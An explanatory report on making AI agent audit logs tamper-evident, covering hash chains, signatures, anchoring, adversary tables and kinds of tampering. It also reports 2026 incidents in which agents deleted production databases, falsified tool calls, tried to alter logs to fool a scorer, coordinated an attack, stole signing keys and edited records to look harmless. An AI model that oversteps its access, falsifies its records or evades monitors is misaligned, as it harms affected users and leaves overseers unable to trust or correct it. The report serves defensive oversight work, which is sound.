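# Tamper-resistance of audit logs and distributed ledgers for monitoring AI systems

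## What an audit log of an AI system records, and the tools that protect it

An audit log is a chronological record that lets someone later work out what a system did. Such logs became important for AI systems once models began to take actions as well as answer questions. Models now run commands, change databases and send emails, often for hours with nobody watching. When one of those actions does damage, the log is usually the main evidence of what happened, and the people who need to read it may have good reason not to trust the people who kept it. Tamper-resistance techniques aim to make a log hard to alter afterwards, or at least to make any alteration hard to hide. Some use a distributed ledger, of which blockchains are the best-known kind. A distributed ledger is a shared record that many separate parties hold copies of.

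Most of the tools that protect audit logs are old. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, trace the signed electronic ledger back to 1991 and its use for digital cash to 2008. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, say that the cryptography in their logging system is standard, but that software agents now take the sort of disputable actions that only people and cloud services took before. The EU's AI Act also introduces a logging duty for high-risk systems, which starts to apply in December 2027, but Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the Act does not specify which records would settle a given dispute.

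### A deleted database

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps. The model by itself only produces text, so to get a command run, it outputs a tool call, which is a structured request with the name of a tool and the arguments to use. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request, feeds the result back to the model and usually writes a line about it, called a log entry, in the log. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and its harness. The auditor is whoever checks the log afterwards. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole study on the fact that the auditor was not present when the agent acted.

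In July 2025 the coding agent of Replit, a software-building platform, wiped a live database during a code freeze. The data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When questioned, the agent generated a statement that it had ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. That statement is weak evidence, since a language model can produce a fluent account of events even when the account is inaccurate. In April 2026 an agent running the model Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with all the backups. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the outage lasted 30 hours.

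A hypothetical coding agent makes 100,000 tool calls at one per second, which takes about 28 hours. Each log entry takes up 512 bytes, so the whole log is only about 51 megabytes. Call 70,000, about nineteen hours in, deletes a client's database. The client later says nobody approved the deletion, the operator says somebody did, and an auditor gets the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the 512 bytes per entry on a prototype and calculated costs for 100,000 events at one per second. They acknowledge that real agents work in bursts, so the steady pace is a simplification. At that pace, the nine-second PocketOS deletion would fill nine of the 100,000 entries.

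### What one entry holds

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose eight fields for each entry. For call 70,000 they might look like this:

| Field | Possible content for call 70,000 |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | The model's request: run "drop database clients" |
| Policy check | Rule "destructive commands need a person's approval", version 4; verdict: escalate |
| Human approval | Who approved, what prompt that person saw, and when; or nothing |
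| Execution | The exact command as it went to the database server |
| Effect | The server's reply, or an error |
| Context | Fingerprints of the documents and earlier outputs that fed into the call; environment: production |
| Code | Versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation | The other agent that passed on the task, if there was one |

The log records both the proposed action and its execution because the two can differ if something between the model and the server, such as a bug in the harness, changes the command. The log deliberately omits the model's written reasoning. This reasoning varies between providers and versions and raises privacy and intellectual-property problems, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it.

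Many real logs hold less than this. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the returned data, and classifies such an action as covered but not recoverable. The entry would be close to useless to the client, because "database call, nineteen hours in" could equally describe a deletion or a harmless read. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry holds, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent kept the rule, however many other events the log contains. If the approval field is missing, for example, nobody can settle the argument over call 70,000 from the other seven fields.

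Even a filled approval field may be weak evidence that an action was authorized. In Zhao's constructed example, an email agent logs a confirmation from its own chat window, but the company's authorization server, which issues permissions, has no matching permission on file. The log entry shows only that an interface registered a confirmation under somebody's account. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore propose that the approver cryptographically sign the specific action.

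Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) divide the records differently in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The user's software, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records of conversations, actions, delegations and permission changes, and a common identifier links them. This takes more coordination, but call 70,000 would then be recorded by the database service as well as the harness.

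### Unchanged, complete, true, obtainable

The auditor needs to ask four questions about the log, and a good answer to one does not imply a good answer to the others.

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them. Cryptography is strongest at checking this property. If the operator changed an earlier entry from "drop database" to "read database" on the day of the complaint, the right tools would expose the edit.

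The tools help much less in establishing whether every event is in the log. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, then saved a record that omitted both the reply and the rejection. Nobody had tampered with these records and nothing in them was false, but a reader could not tell that anything was missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal of their system, which protects only the events that reach the recorder.

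A log can pass a tamper check even when its entries are false. Dai and colleagues also altered a harness so that, in 14 runs, it recorded a sentence the model had never produced. The harness sealed its own record with a hash chain (explained below), and the chain verified in all 14 runs. Yaga and colleagues make the same point about blockchains, which can store what a person or a sensor enters but may have no way to check it against the world. Zhao borrows a long-standing distinction from financial auditing between whether recorded events occurred and whether every event was recorded, which auditors call completeness.

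A fingerprint of a log on a public blockchain proves that the log existed, but an auditor can't read the log if its only copy is gone. In Zhao's worked case, an authorization server's log for one hour disappeared during a storage migration. An email sent in that hour has no permission on record, but Zhao classifies it as "undecidable" because the permission may have existed. An operator can also refuse to hand over the log, so a draft IETF profile for agent records calls for evidence that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation.

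### Why "tamper-proof" is the wrong word

Zhao lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make, and classifies the tamper-proof part as something no evidence can establish. An auditor can check signatures and compare the log with a summary kept by someone else. If the log passes, the auditor has found no tampering of the kinds those checks can detect, but has not proved that tampering is impossible.

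Yaga and colleagues define a tamper-evident process as one that makes alterations easy to detect, and a tamper-resistant process as one that makes them difficult, costly or both. A paper seal on an envelope is tamper-evident because anyone can tear it but the tear shows. A safe is tamper-resistant, but much less so against someone who has the combination. The operator of an audit log is often in that position, so a claim of tamper-resistance means little unless it names the adversary. Yaga and colleagues also caution that "immutable", the usual word for blockchains, is "not strictly true", because participants can replace blocks under some conditions.

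### The tools

A hash function turns data of nearly any size into a short fingerprint, or hash. The common one, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. A tiny change in the input produces a hash with no visible relation to the old one. For example, the hash of the text "1" begins 6b86b273, and that of "2" begins d4735e3a. It is infeasible to recover an input from its hash or to find two inputs with the same hash. Yaga and colleagues estimate that the entire Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, would need about 36 trillion years to produce such a pair.

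In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. A toy version can be checked by hand. Each action has a three-digit code, and an entry's hash is calculated by adding its code to the previous hash, multiplying the sum by 31 and keeping the last three digits. The first entry uses 000 as the previous hash. In this example, someone later changes entry 1 from 417 (delete a database) to 418 (read a database).

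| Entry | Action code | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint | Own fingerprint, recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 417, later 418 | 000 | 927 | 958 |
| 2 | 250 (list files) | 927 | 487 | 448 |
| 3 | 603 (run tests) | 487 | 790 | 581 |

If the forger changes only the action code, the auditor recomputes the fingerprint of entry 1 and gets 958, which doesn't match the 927 stored in entry 2. A more careful forger also rewrites entries 2 and 3, so that the whole chain is consistent again. The log then ends in 581 instead of 790, but only someone who wrote down the old final fingerprint can detect the change.

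With the toy fingerprint, a forger can hide one edit by making another. If the forger also changes entry 2's code from 250 to 219, the entry's fingerprint is 487 again, and entry 3 fits without any change. SHA-256 is designed to prevent this, and nobody knows how to find such a compensating edit for it.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which tool calls an agent may make, uses a chain of this kind. Each row holds a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. A checking routine recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break, which may be a gap in the sequence numbers, a stored previous hash that doesn't match the previous row, or a row that doesn't match its own hash. As in the toy example, if someone with enough privileges rewrites the whole table, the change can be detected only by comparing the table with a copy of the latest hash kept outside the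 system.

A message authentication code adds a secret key. The harness computes a short tag from the entry and the key, and anyone with the same key can recompute the tag and compare. An intruder who edits entry 70,000 but lacks the key cannot produce the new tag. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so the operator's tags cannot convince the client that the operator left the log unaltered.

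Digital signatures solve that problem with a pair of keys. The operator signs entry 70,000 with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures. If the client already holds the signed entry, the operator cannot plausibly deny signing it. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs highest on their four-step scale of integrity, above hash-chained logs, append-only logs and logs with no protection. That ranking is fair when the threat comes from outsiders, but it overrates signed logs when the operator is the suspect, because whoever holds the private key can rewrite the log and sign the new version.

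A Merkle root is a single hash that represents a whole batch of entries. For a batch of four, a program hashes each entry, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results into one. Changing any entry changes the root, and the structure also allows short proofs that a given entry belongs to the batch. In batches of 100, the coding agent's 51-megabyte log yields 1,000 roots, which take up 32 kilobytes. An outside party can therefore store roots covering every entry in little space.

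A timestamping authority can receive a hash from a log's operator and return a signed statement that binds the hash to a time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) builds on this technique, which is standardized in RFC 3161. Suppose the authority stamps a root hash covering entry 70,000 on Tuesday, and the client complains on Wednesday. The operator cannot have written the entry in response to the complaint, but the entry could still have been false when it was stamped.

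A distributed ledger is a record kept by many parties. Suppose five companies each hold a copy and agree that a new entry counts once three of them accept it. That rule is a simple consensus model, a procedure for agreeing on one version of the ledger. If the operator is one of the five and alters its own copy, the other four still match each other. Counting votes this way would fail on a public blockchain, which anyone may join, because one person could pose as a thousand participants. Bitcoin therefore ties influence to computing work, and other networks tie it to deposits of cryptocurrency.

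The log itself can be kept outside the ledger. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish only a 32-byte root per batch, plus a pointer to the previous one, and store the entries elsewhere. How much protection the ledger adds depends on who runs the computers that hold it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* observes that an append-only log inside the operator's domain may be tamper-evident and still leave the auditor relying on the operator. A ledger with five copies has the same weakness if all five are on the operator's machines.

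## Who might tamper with the log, and what they could do to it

Whether a hash chain or a ledger protects a log entry depends on who wants to change it, what they can write to, and when they gained access. If an intruder breaks in on Wednesday, other people may already hold copies of Tuesday's log, but an operator who meant to cheat from the start can ensure that no honest copy ever exists.

### The compromise-time boundary

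Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a method for protecting a log on a machine that an attacker may later capture. The method protects entries written before the capture but not later ones, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for their recorder for AI agents, which cannot guarantee that new entries are true once an attacker has fully compromised the host.

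*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier version of the work by Schneier and Kelsey, describes what the attacker gains. The logging machine seals each entry with a secret key and then replaces the key in a way nobody can reverse. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key and can recompute all the others. An attacker who arrives just after call 70,040 finds 70,040 entries and the key for the next one. He can delete as many entries as he likes, but he cannot forge a replacement for entry 70,000, because its key no longer exists on that machine. The trusted machine detects the damage when the two machines next communicate. The scheme has a small gap, because an entry is unprotected if the attacker arrives after the machine writes it but before the machine replaces the key.

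Cryptography can reveal that log entries were deleted, but it cannot prevent the deletion. Preventing it requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. They also concede that their scheme is only interesting when the logging machine lacks a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine, because otherwise it could send each entry there as soon as it was written.

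The coding agent's log gains only one 512-byte entry per second, so bandwidth is not an obstacle. Finding a machine that both the client and the operator trust is harder.

Anchoring requires less trust and even less data. The operator puts the root of each batch, or epoch, in a place where the root cannot be changed later, such as a public blockchain. Suppose the operator does this after every 100 calls, and the intruder again arrives just after call 70,040. Anchored roots cover the first 70,000 entries, so any change to those will be detectable. The harness recorded the next 40 entries accurately, but they fall in the compromise window, and the intruder can rewrite them without detection if only a plain hash chain protects them. The remaining 29,960 will contain whatever the intruder chooses. If the break-in had come 41 seconds earlier, the intruder would also have chosen the contents of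 the entry for the database deletion.

The same boundary applies to insiders, though people usually discuss it in terms of hacking. An operator that was honest until the client complained on Wednesday is like an intruder who arrived on Wednesday, and it can't change the entries covered by Tuesday's anchored roots without detection. If the operator was dishonest before the first call, t comes before entry 1 and the boundary protects none of the log.

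### The adversaries

| Adversary | Can write to | From when | Keys it holds | What must stay honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | The harness's host and any log on it | The break-in at time t | Whatever keys are on the host at t | Some place off the host that received entries or roots before t |
| The agent | Anything its tools can reach, often including the log file | Its first tool call | None by design, plus any it finds | The harness, and the barrier between the agent's tools and the log |
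| Faulty or dishonest harness | Every entry, as it writes it | The first entry | The key that seals the log | A party outside the harness with its own record of the same events |
| Operator | The harness, the stored log, the network path and the monitoring | Before the first entry | All its own keys, but not those of outside services | At least one outside service, and whoever holds the roots |
| Keeper of the log or ledger | The stored copies, and what each reader sees | The first submission | The log's signing key, but not the harness's | Readers or outside witnesses who compare what they received |
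| Coalition of these | Everything its members can write to | The moment they start to cooperate | All its members' keys | Someone outside the coalition who holds relevant evidence |

Against the outside intruder, Bindschaedler and colleagues require at least one of three conditions to hold: the anchored roots stay available and unchanged, the auditor's keys and any outside monitoring systems escape compromise, or a copy of the raw log left the host before t. This requirement is lenient, because with the roots alone the client could tell that somebody altered entry 70,000 but not what it used to contain.

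Agents often have more access to their own logs than they need. Operating systems protect their logs with strict file permissions or a setting that only allows additions. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents instead keep a simple text log that a malicious tool or skill (an add-on package of instructions and code) can overwrite. An outsider can plant instructions in a document that the agent will read, and the agent then uses its own permissions to tamper with the log, so the outsider doesn't have to break into anything.

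A harness can corrupt the log without a break-in, because it writes the entries and holds the sealing key. Malice isn't required either, since the altered harness and the dropped replies in Dai and colleagues' experiments leave the auditor equally misinformed.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) describes an unusually strong adversarial operator, which controls the agent, the software it runs on, the network path and all of the operator's monitoring. It lacks only the signing keys of the outside services the agent calls and the private key of the agent's owner, meaning the person the agent acts for. Figuera proposes that each service sign a receipt for what it received. This operator could not forge the database service's receipt for call 70,000, but it could avoid receipts by never calling a service that issues them, a gap Figuera acknowledges. A more ordinary problem is that if the client's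 database ran on the operator's own servers, no outside service saw the deletion.

The keeper of the log can lose entries, delay them, or show different readers different versions, but it cannot forge an entry with the harness's signature.

Coalitions are the hardest case. If every service colludes with the operator, Figuera's scheme cannot detect what they jointly invent, so its strength grows with the number of independent services. Schneier and Kelsey offer a low-overhead way to make collusion harder. Two logging machines exchange the current hashes of their chains, and each records the other's hash in its own log. Anyone who wants to rewrite one log must then rewrite the other as well, and if many machines are linked this way, the coalition would have to be large. This helps only if different people control the machines.

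### The kinds of tampering

The next table uses one more term. A checkpoint is a signed statement of a log's size and root at a given moment.

| Tampering | Example | A check that exposes it | Checks that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | "Drop database" becomes "read database" | Recomputing the hash chain | Counting the entries |
| Deletion | Entry 70,000 disappears | Recomputing the chain; looking for gaps in the sequence numbers | Verifying each remaining signature by itself |
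| Truncation of the tail | The log ends at entry 69,999 | Comparing with a later entry or checkpoint held elsewhere | Recomputing the chain |
| Reordering | An approval moves from after the deletion to before it | Recomputing the chain | Counting the entries |
| Backdated insertion | Somebody writes an approval on Wednesday and dates it Tuesday | Comparing with a root anchored on Tuesday | Reading the entry's own date; verifying its signature |
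| Rewriting the whole chain | The forger edits entry 70,000 and recomputes every later hash | Comparing with a hash or root held elsewhere | Recomputing the chain; verifying signatures, if the forger has the key |
| Rollback | The operator restores an old backup of the log and carries on from there | Comparing with a newer checkpoint | Any check on the restored copy alone |
| Equivocation | The client and the auditor receive different logs | Comparing their checkpoints | Any check that one reader makes alone |
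| Omission or fabrication at the moment of writing | The harness skips entry 70,000 or writes a false one | Comparing with another party's record of the call | Chains, signatures, roots and ledgers |
| Loss by overload | The recorder drops entries while it is busy | Sequence numbers, if the harness assigns them before the loss; another party's count | Recomputing the chain, if numbering comes after the loss |
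| Delayed anchoring | The operator holds back a root until it has finished editing | Comparing the anchoring time with a promised schedule | Proving that the entry belongs to the anchored batch |

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their full system against edits, deletions, reordering and forks (their word for equivocation). It detected all of them, with no false alarms. An edited entry is practically certain to have a different hash, so the test mainly confirms that the code implements the mathematics correctly. All four attacks also need an entry that already exists, so the test did not cover omission.

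Truncation is easy to miss because the shortened log is still valid. In the toy chain from the previous section, removing the third entry leaves a chain that ends in 487 and passes every recomputation. To prevent this, Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a final closing entry and destroy its key. An attacker who cuts the log short cannot create a valid closing entry at the earlier point, because the key for that position is gone. Without a closing entry, the auditor has to learn from an outside source how many entries the log had.

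An adversary might also try to remove a whole epoch unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues guard against this by hashing each epoch's Merkle root together with the previous epoch's published root and publishing the result. If epoch 700, which records the database deletion, is removed from the operator's files, the operator can no longer produce anything that matches the published root for epoch 701.

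Rollback resembles truncation, except that the adversary restores a complete older state, perhaps including its counters and keys, and the log grows again from there. After a few hours the new log may be longer than the one it replaced, so the auditor can't rely on length alone to detect the rollback and has to check that the new log still begins with the entries covered by the old checkpoint. Schneier and Kelsey worried about a related attack, in which someone restarts a log from the same initial key, so their machine never stores that key in readable form.

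The date inside an entry proves very little, because whoever steals a service's signing key can sign a receipt and date it to before the theft, when everyone still trusted the key. Figuera therefore decides whether a key was still good from the time a public log accepted the receipt, and ignores the date in the receipt. The thief can't choose that time unless the log's keeper helps.

An operator can equivocate even with a public blockchain. In the system of Bindschaedler and colleagues, if one operator identity anchors two different roots for the same epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. But the auditor has to know which identity and contract (the small program on the blockchain that stores the roots) to look at. An operator that secretly ran two contracts could send the client to one and the auditor to the other, and each would see a consistent history.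 To guard against this, the client and the auditor would need to compare what they see or get the contract's address from the same signed document.

Anchoring can be delayed for innocent reasons. Many of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, rely on a single computer to order transactions. If that computer fails or rejects the operator's transactions, unanchored roots accumulate and the compromise window widens, though earlier anchors remain valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that users can often bypass that computer and submit transactions to the underlying chain. Still, an auditor who sees a six-hour gap between anchors cannot tell from the gap alone whether a network failed or someone wanted time to alter the log.

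Overload can also be accidental. In July 2026, before the attack described below, AI agents at OpenAI sent so much traffic to an internal software-package server that it became unavailable. A log recorder receiving that much traffic might drop entries.

### What agents did in 2026

Until recently, the agent was a mostly theoretical adversary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection it assembled for a risk assessment covering February to March 2026. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and deceived somebody, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs.

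That zero could be an undercount, because nobody could have submitted a case in which the agent erased its traces well enough. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The 44 cases are also not a random sample. Of these, 18 are the ones METR found most interesting in its own tests, 24 come from public documents (21 of them from Anthropic), and companies shared 2 anonymously.

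METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, provides better support. It found that agents were strong at discovering vulnerabilities but significantly weaker at stealth, and that they could not hide a large unauthorized operation from an active company investigation. However, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. So at that point, much of the protection came from the models' limited skill and from their planning in readable text.

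In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which each agent was supposed to work alone. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. More importantly, about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96, contained tool calls that the agent had falsified, so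 the transcript did not match what had run or what had been returned.

All the falsified calls that METR found were small, obvious tests. METR found no case of an agent changing an earlier part of its real transcript. Many tried to alter log files within their reach, but those files did not hold the real transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a separate mechanism. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer rather than a human reader. The percentages describe only agents that had joined the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so they are not estimates for agents in general.

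OpenAI's technical report on the incident seems to disagree with METR. It says that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR, however, found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Both can be right if OpenAI means that no agent altered a log entry after the system wrote it. In that case, the logs kept their integrity but contained entries that were fabricated when written. If OpenAI means that its graders and monitors never received a falsified result, the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

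The incident also shows why the time of compromise matters. By July 19, agents had obtained administrator access to the system that held their message board, so they could have deleted or edited messages fairly easily before investigators copied the board on July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that agents materially altered the record, because it saw no successful deletion and little motive for one, but it cannot rule that out. An outside copy or an anchored root from July 18 would have let investigators determine whether messages up to that date had been altered.

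The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When somebody publicly challenged one agent's contribution to an open-source project, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Users of public websites can normally edit their own posts, so the edit shows more about the agent's willingness to alter a record than its skill at doing so. AISI reports no tampering with its own records of the runs.

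AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and some prompts led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI is also unsure how far the agent thought it was in a fictional scenario. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it hides the human decisions behind the incident, in which people asked a system to hack and it did. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI systems, replies in effect that similar behaviour keeps appearing at several developers even though they have every incentive to remove it. This disagreement matters less for the design of a log than it might seem, because the log has to withstand an agent that alters records whether the cause is a persistent tendency or a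 badly written task.

### What more capable AI changes

The first concern is how fast AI agents can work. After running their first code on a Hugging Face server, the agents gained administrative access across several of the company's clusters in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's account, reported that they made 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed. Agents can try nearly every possible way in, while a human intruder has to choose which are worth trying. An operator that anchors its log once a day may have chosen that interval with a slow human intruder in mind. At one call per second, daily anchoring leaves up to 86,400 entries exposed, and hourly anchoring leaves up to 3,600.

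Many copies of one model can also act as a coalition without anyone arranging it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident shared tools and discoveries, and some ran experiments that risked their own tasks to gain information for the rest. A failed tampering attempt therefore did not end the effort, as it might for a lone intruder, because the other agents learned from it. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a human to what the others were doing, but none of them did so. Agents in the AISI tests picked up accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left for them. An operator that asks one copy of a model to vouch for another copy's log gets much less independence than the number of copies suggests.

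An agent that is good at finding software flaws can cross the boundaries in the table of adversaries. Agents are supposed to hold no keys, but during the incident they exploited previously unknown flaws in the package server and obtained the key that signs its administrator credentials. OpenAI reports that six days later, agents running a different model found the key material the first group had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A log on another machine is therefore only as isolated as the software between the two machines is secure. OpenAI's response is to use several independent controls, so that agents must defeat all of them at once. For logs, this favours keeping copies or roots with organisations that run different software and share no credentials with the operator.

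The auditor may be an AI model too. METR had too many transcripts to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One summary did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. A search for falsified tool calls missed several, including some by the agent that had founded the message board. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have detected them.

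An AI auditor writes the summary that people read instead of the log. It cannot change the log, so no seal or ledger guards against its mistakes. The log entries may also influence it. The AISI tests included attempts to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them. If entry 69,990 contained such an instruction, all the hashes and signatures would still be valid, and the auditor would read the instruction ten entries before the one that records the deleted database.

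## Choosing who writes the record

In most deployments, only the harness writes the log, and the harness belongs to the operator, who may be a party to the dispute. Zhao proves that no seal on that log, however good, can show that the log is complete.

### Two histories with the same log

Suppose the operator claims that a person approved every destructive command the coding agent ran. Two different histories could lie behind its log. In history A, the agent ran two destructive commands, a person approved both, and the harness logged both. In history B, the agent ran the same two commands and a third that nobody approved, but the harness left out the third and numbered its entries so that no gap appeared. The proof then takes four steps:

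1. The two logs are identical, byte for byte, so their hashes, signatures and Merkle roots are identical too.
2. An auditor's rule turns records into a verdict. From the same records it returns the same verdict, whichever history is the real one.
3. The verdict "the claim holds" would be wrong in history B, and "the claim fails" would be wrong in history A.
4. A rule that is never wrong must therefore answer that these records cannot settle the claim.

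When the operator's side alone writes a log, it could always have left out a violation, so even a log that shows no violations can't prove by itself that none occurred. Outside checkpoints don't help, because the operator would submit the same entries whether or not it had left something out.

Zhao's model has two main assumptions. The operator's side, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never invents any. Outside writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the operator cannot alter what they wrote.

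The obvious solution is an outside record that differs between the two histories. If every command had to pass through a database gateway that the operator didn't control, the gateway would log two destructive commands in history A and three in history B. Hardware that proves which code the harness ran could also rule out history B, if that code logs every command.

Another way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to accept some risk of error. The proof concerns rules that are never wrong, and Zhao leaves out the sampling and tolerances that financial auditors use. An auditor who has read the harness's code and seen it work reliably for a year may reasonably believe its log is complete, but that confidence comes from knowing the harness, and the seal doesn't add to it.

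Proving a violation is easier than proving there were none. If the operator's own log shows the deletion, and a complete list of permissions kept by somebody else contains none for it, then the claim is false, assuming the operator's side never logs actions that didn't happen. A faulty harness could log a command it never sent, so a careful auditor would also want outside evidence of the deletion. The missing database is only partial evidence, because it doesn't show whose command removed it.

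### What deployed frameworks record

Dai and colleagues searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They found none. Three frameworks came closest by keeping a log that the framework only adds to, and one of these logs had a checksum that the framework calculates itself.

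An AI model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company did the same and also found no such record. No person rechecked this particular property, and the audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code. Still, anyone who knows of a second writer in one of the sixteen could easily refute the result by pointing to the code.

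According to Figuera, commercial monitoring products such as Langfuse and LangSmith have the same weakness because they collect their traces from inside the agent's own process. Some agents keep only one log and don't protect it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports that log tampering succeeded on three of the four popular personal agents tested, including IronClaw, whose developers made security their main goal.

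### What readers of a single log miss

Dai and colleagues tested how much this matters by having five of the sixteen harnesses fix bugs in code repositories. They used fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each and ran the harnesses with models from three companies in turn.

The aider harness was made to write false records. It added an invented sentence in 14 runs and left out a reply from the model in another 14, and its hash chain verified on all 28.

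SWE-agent failed to save 37 of the 412 tool calls that GPT-5.5 made through it, even though nobody interfered. The gaps affected 19 of 28 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 came in replies that contained several calls at once, 14 had an argument that the harness rejects, and 2 remain unexplained. A rejected call does not run, so most of the missing calls were attempts that did no damage. An auditor might still need them, for example to learn whether the agent had already tried to delete the database and failed.

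Most records in the study were better than this. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. But a reader can't tell from a record's contents whether it is misleading.

Dai and colleagues also changed each of 115 records in one place and asked AI models and people whether someone had altered the copy they were given.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged |
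|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the altered copies, but it also flagged two in five of the clean ones. Sonnet 5 performed best overall but missed half of the alterations.

The same models correctly identified the underlying software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, so their reports would have looked competent. They also overrated their evidence. A mechanical check found that the share of their citations resting on more than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points lower than they had reported.

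Dai and colleagues made their alterations unusually carefully, repairing their editing script five times until Sonnet 5 could not reliably tell the altered copy from the original when shown both side by side. Less careful alterations would be caught more often, and a stronger model might notice more rewritten or invented entries, since these can clash with the rest of the log.

Omissions are harder to detect. When asked only whether a record was a faithful account, Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted honest records more often (11 of 14) than incomplete ones (8 of 14). If an omission leaves no trace, as in history B, even a much better reader cannot detect it from the record alone.

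### Comparing two records

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a second log that the harness cannot write to. They call it a ledger, but it is an ordinary database that only accepts additions and has no distributed copies. Any harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, so the ledger collects information at both points. A proxy, a program that relays traffic between the harness and the model, copies every request and reply. Another recorder logs every process start, file change and exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure).

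The auditor then compares the two logs in both directions. For the coding agent, the comparison might look like this:

| Harness's log | Outside log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks to list the tables | Model asks to list the tables | Match |
| No entry | Model asks to drop the database | The harness left something out |
| Model reports that it made a backup | No entry | The harness added something |
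| Tool reports "12 tests passed" | Tool reports "12 tests failed" | The harness changed something |

Searching in only one direction would miss either the omission or the invention. The comparison is mechanical, and splitting each log format into comparable pieces takes only 15 to 26 lines of code. The comparison also needs a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message.

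On the 28 deliberately false records, the comparison found every falsehood. In three harder tests, it had to read one unfamiliar record at a time:

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged for additions or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records from DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named in advance; 1 with all exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
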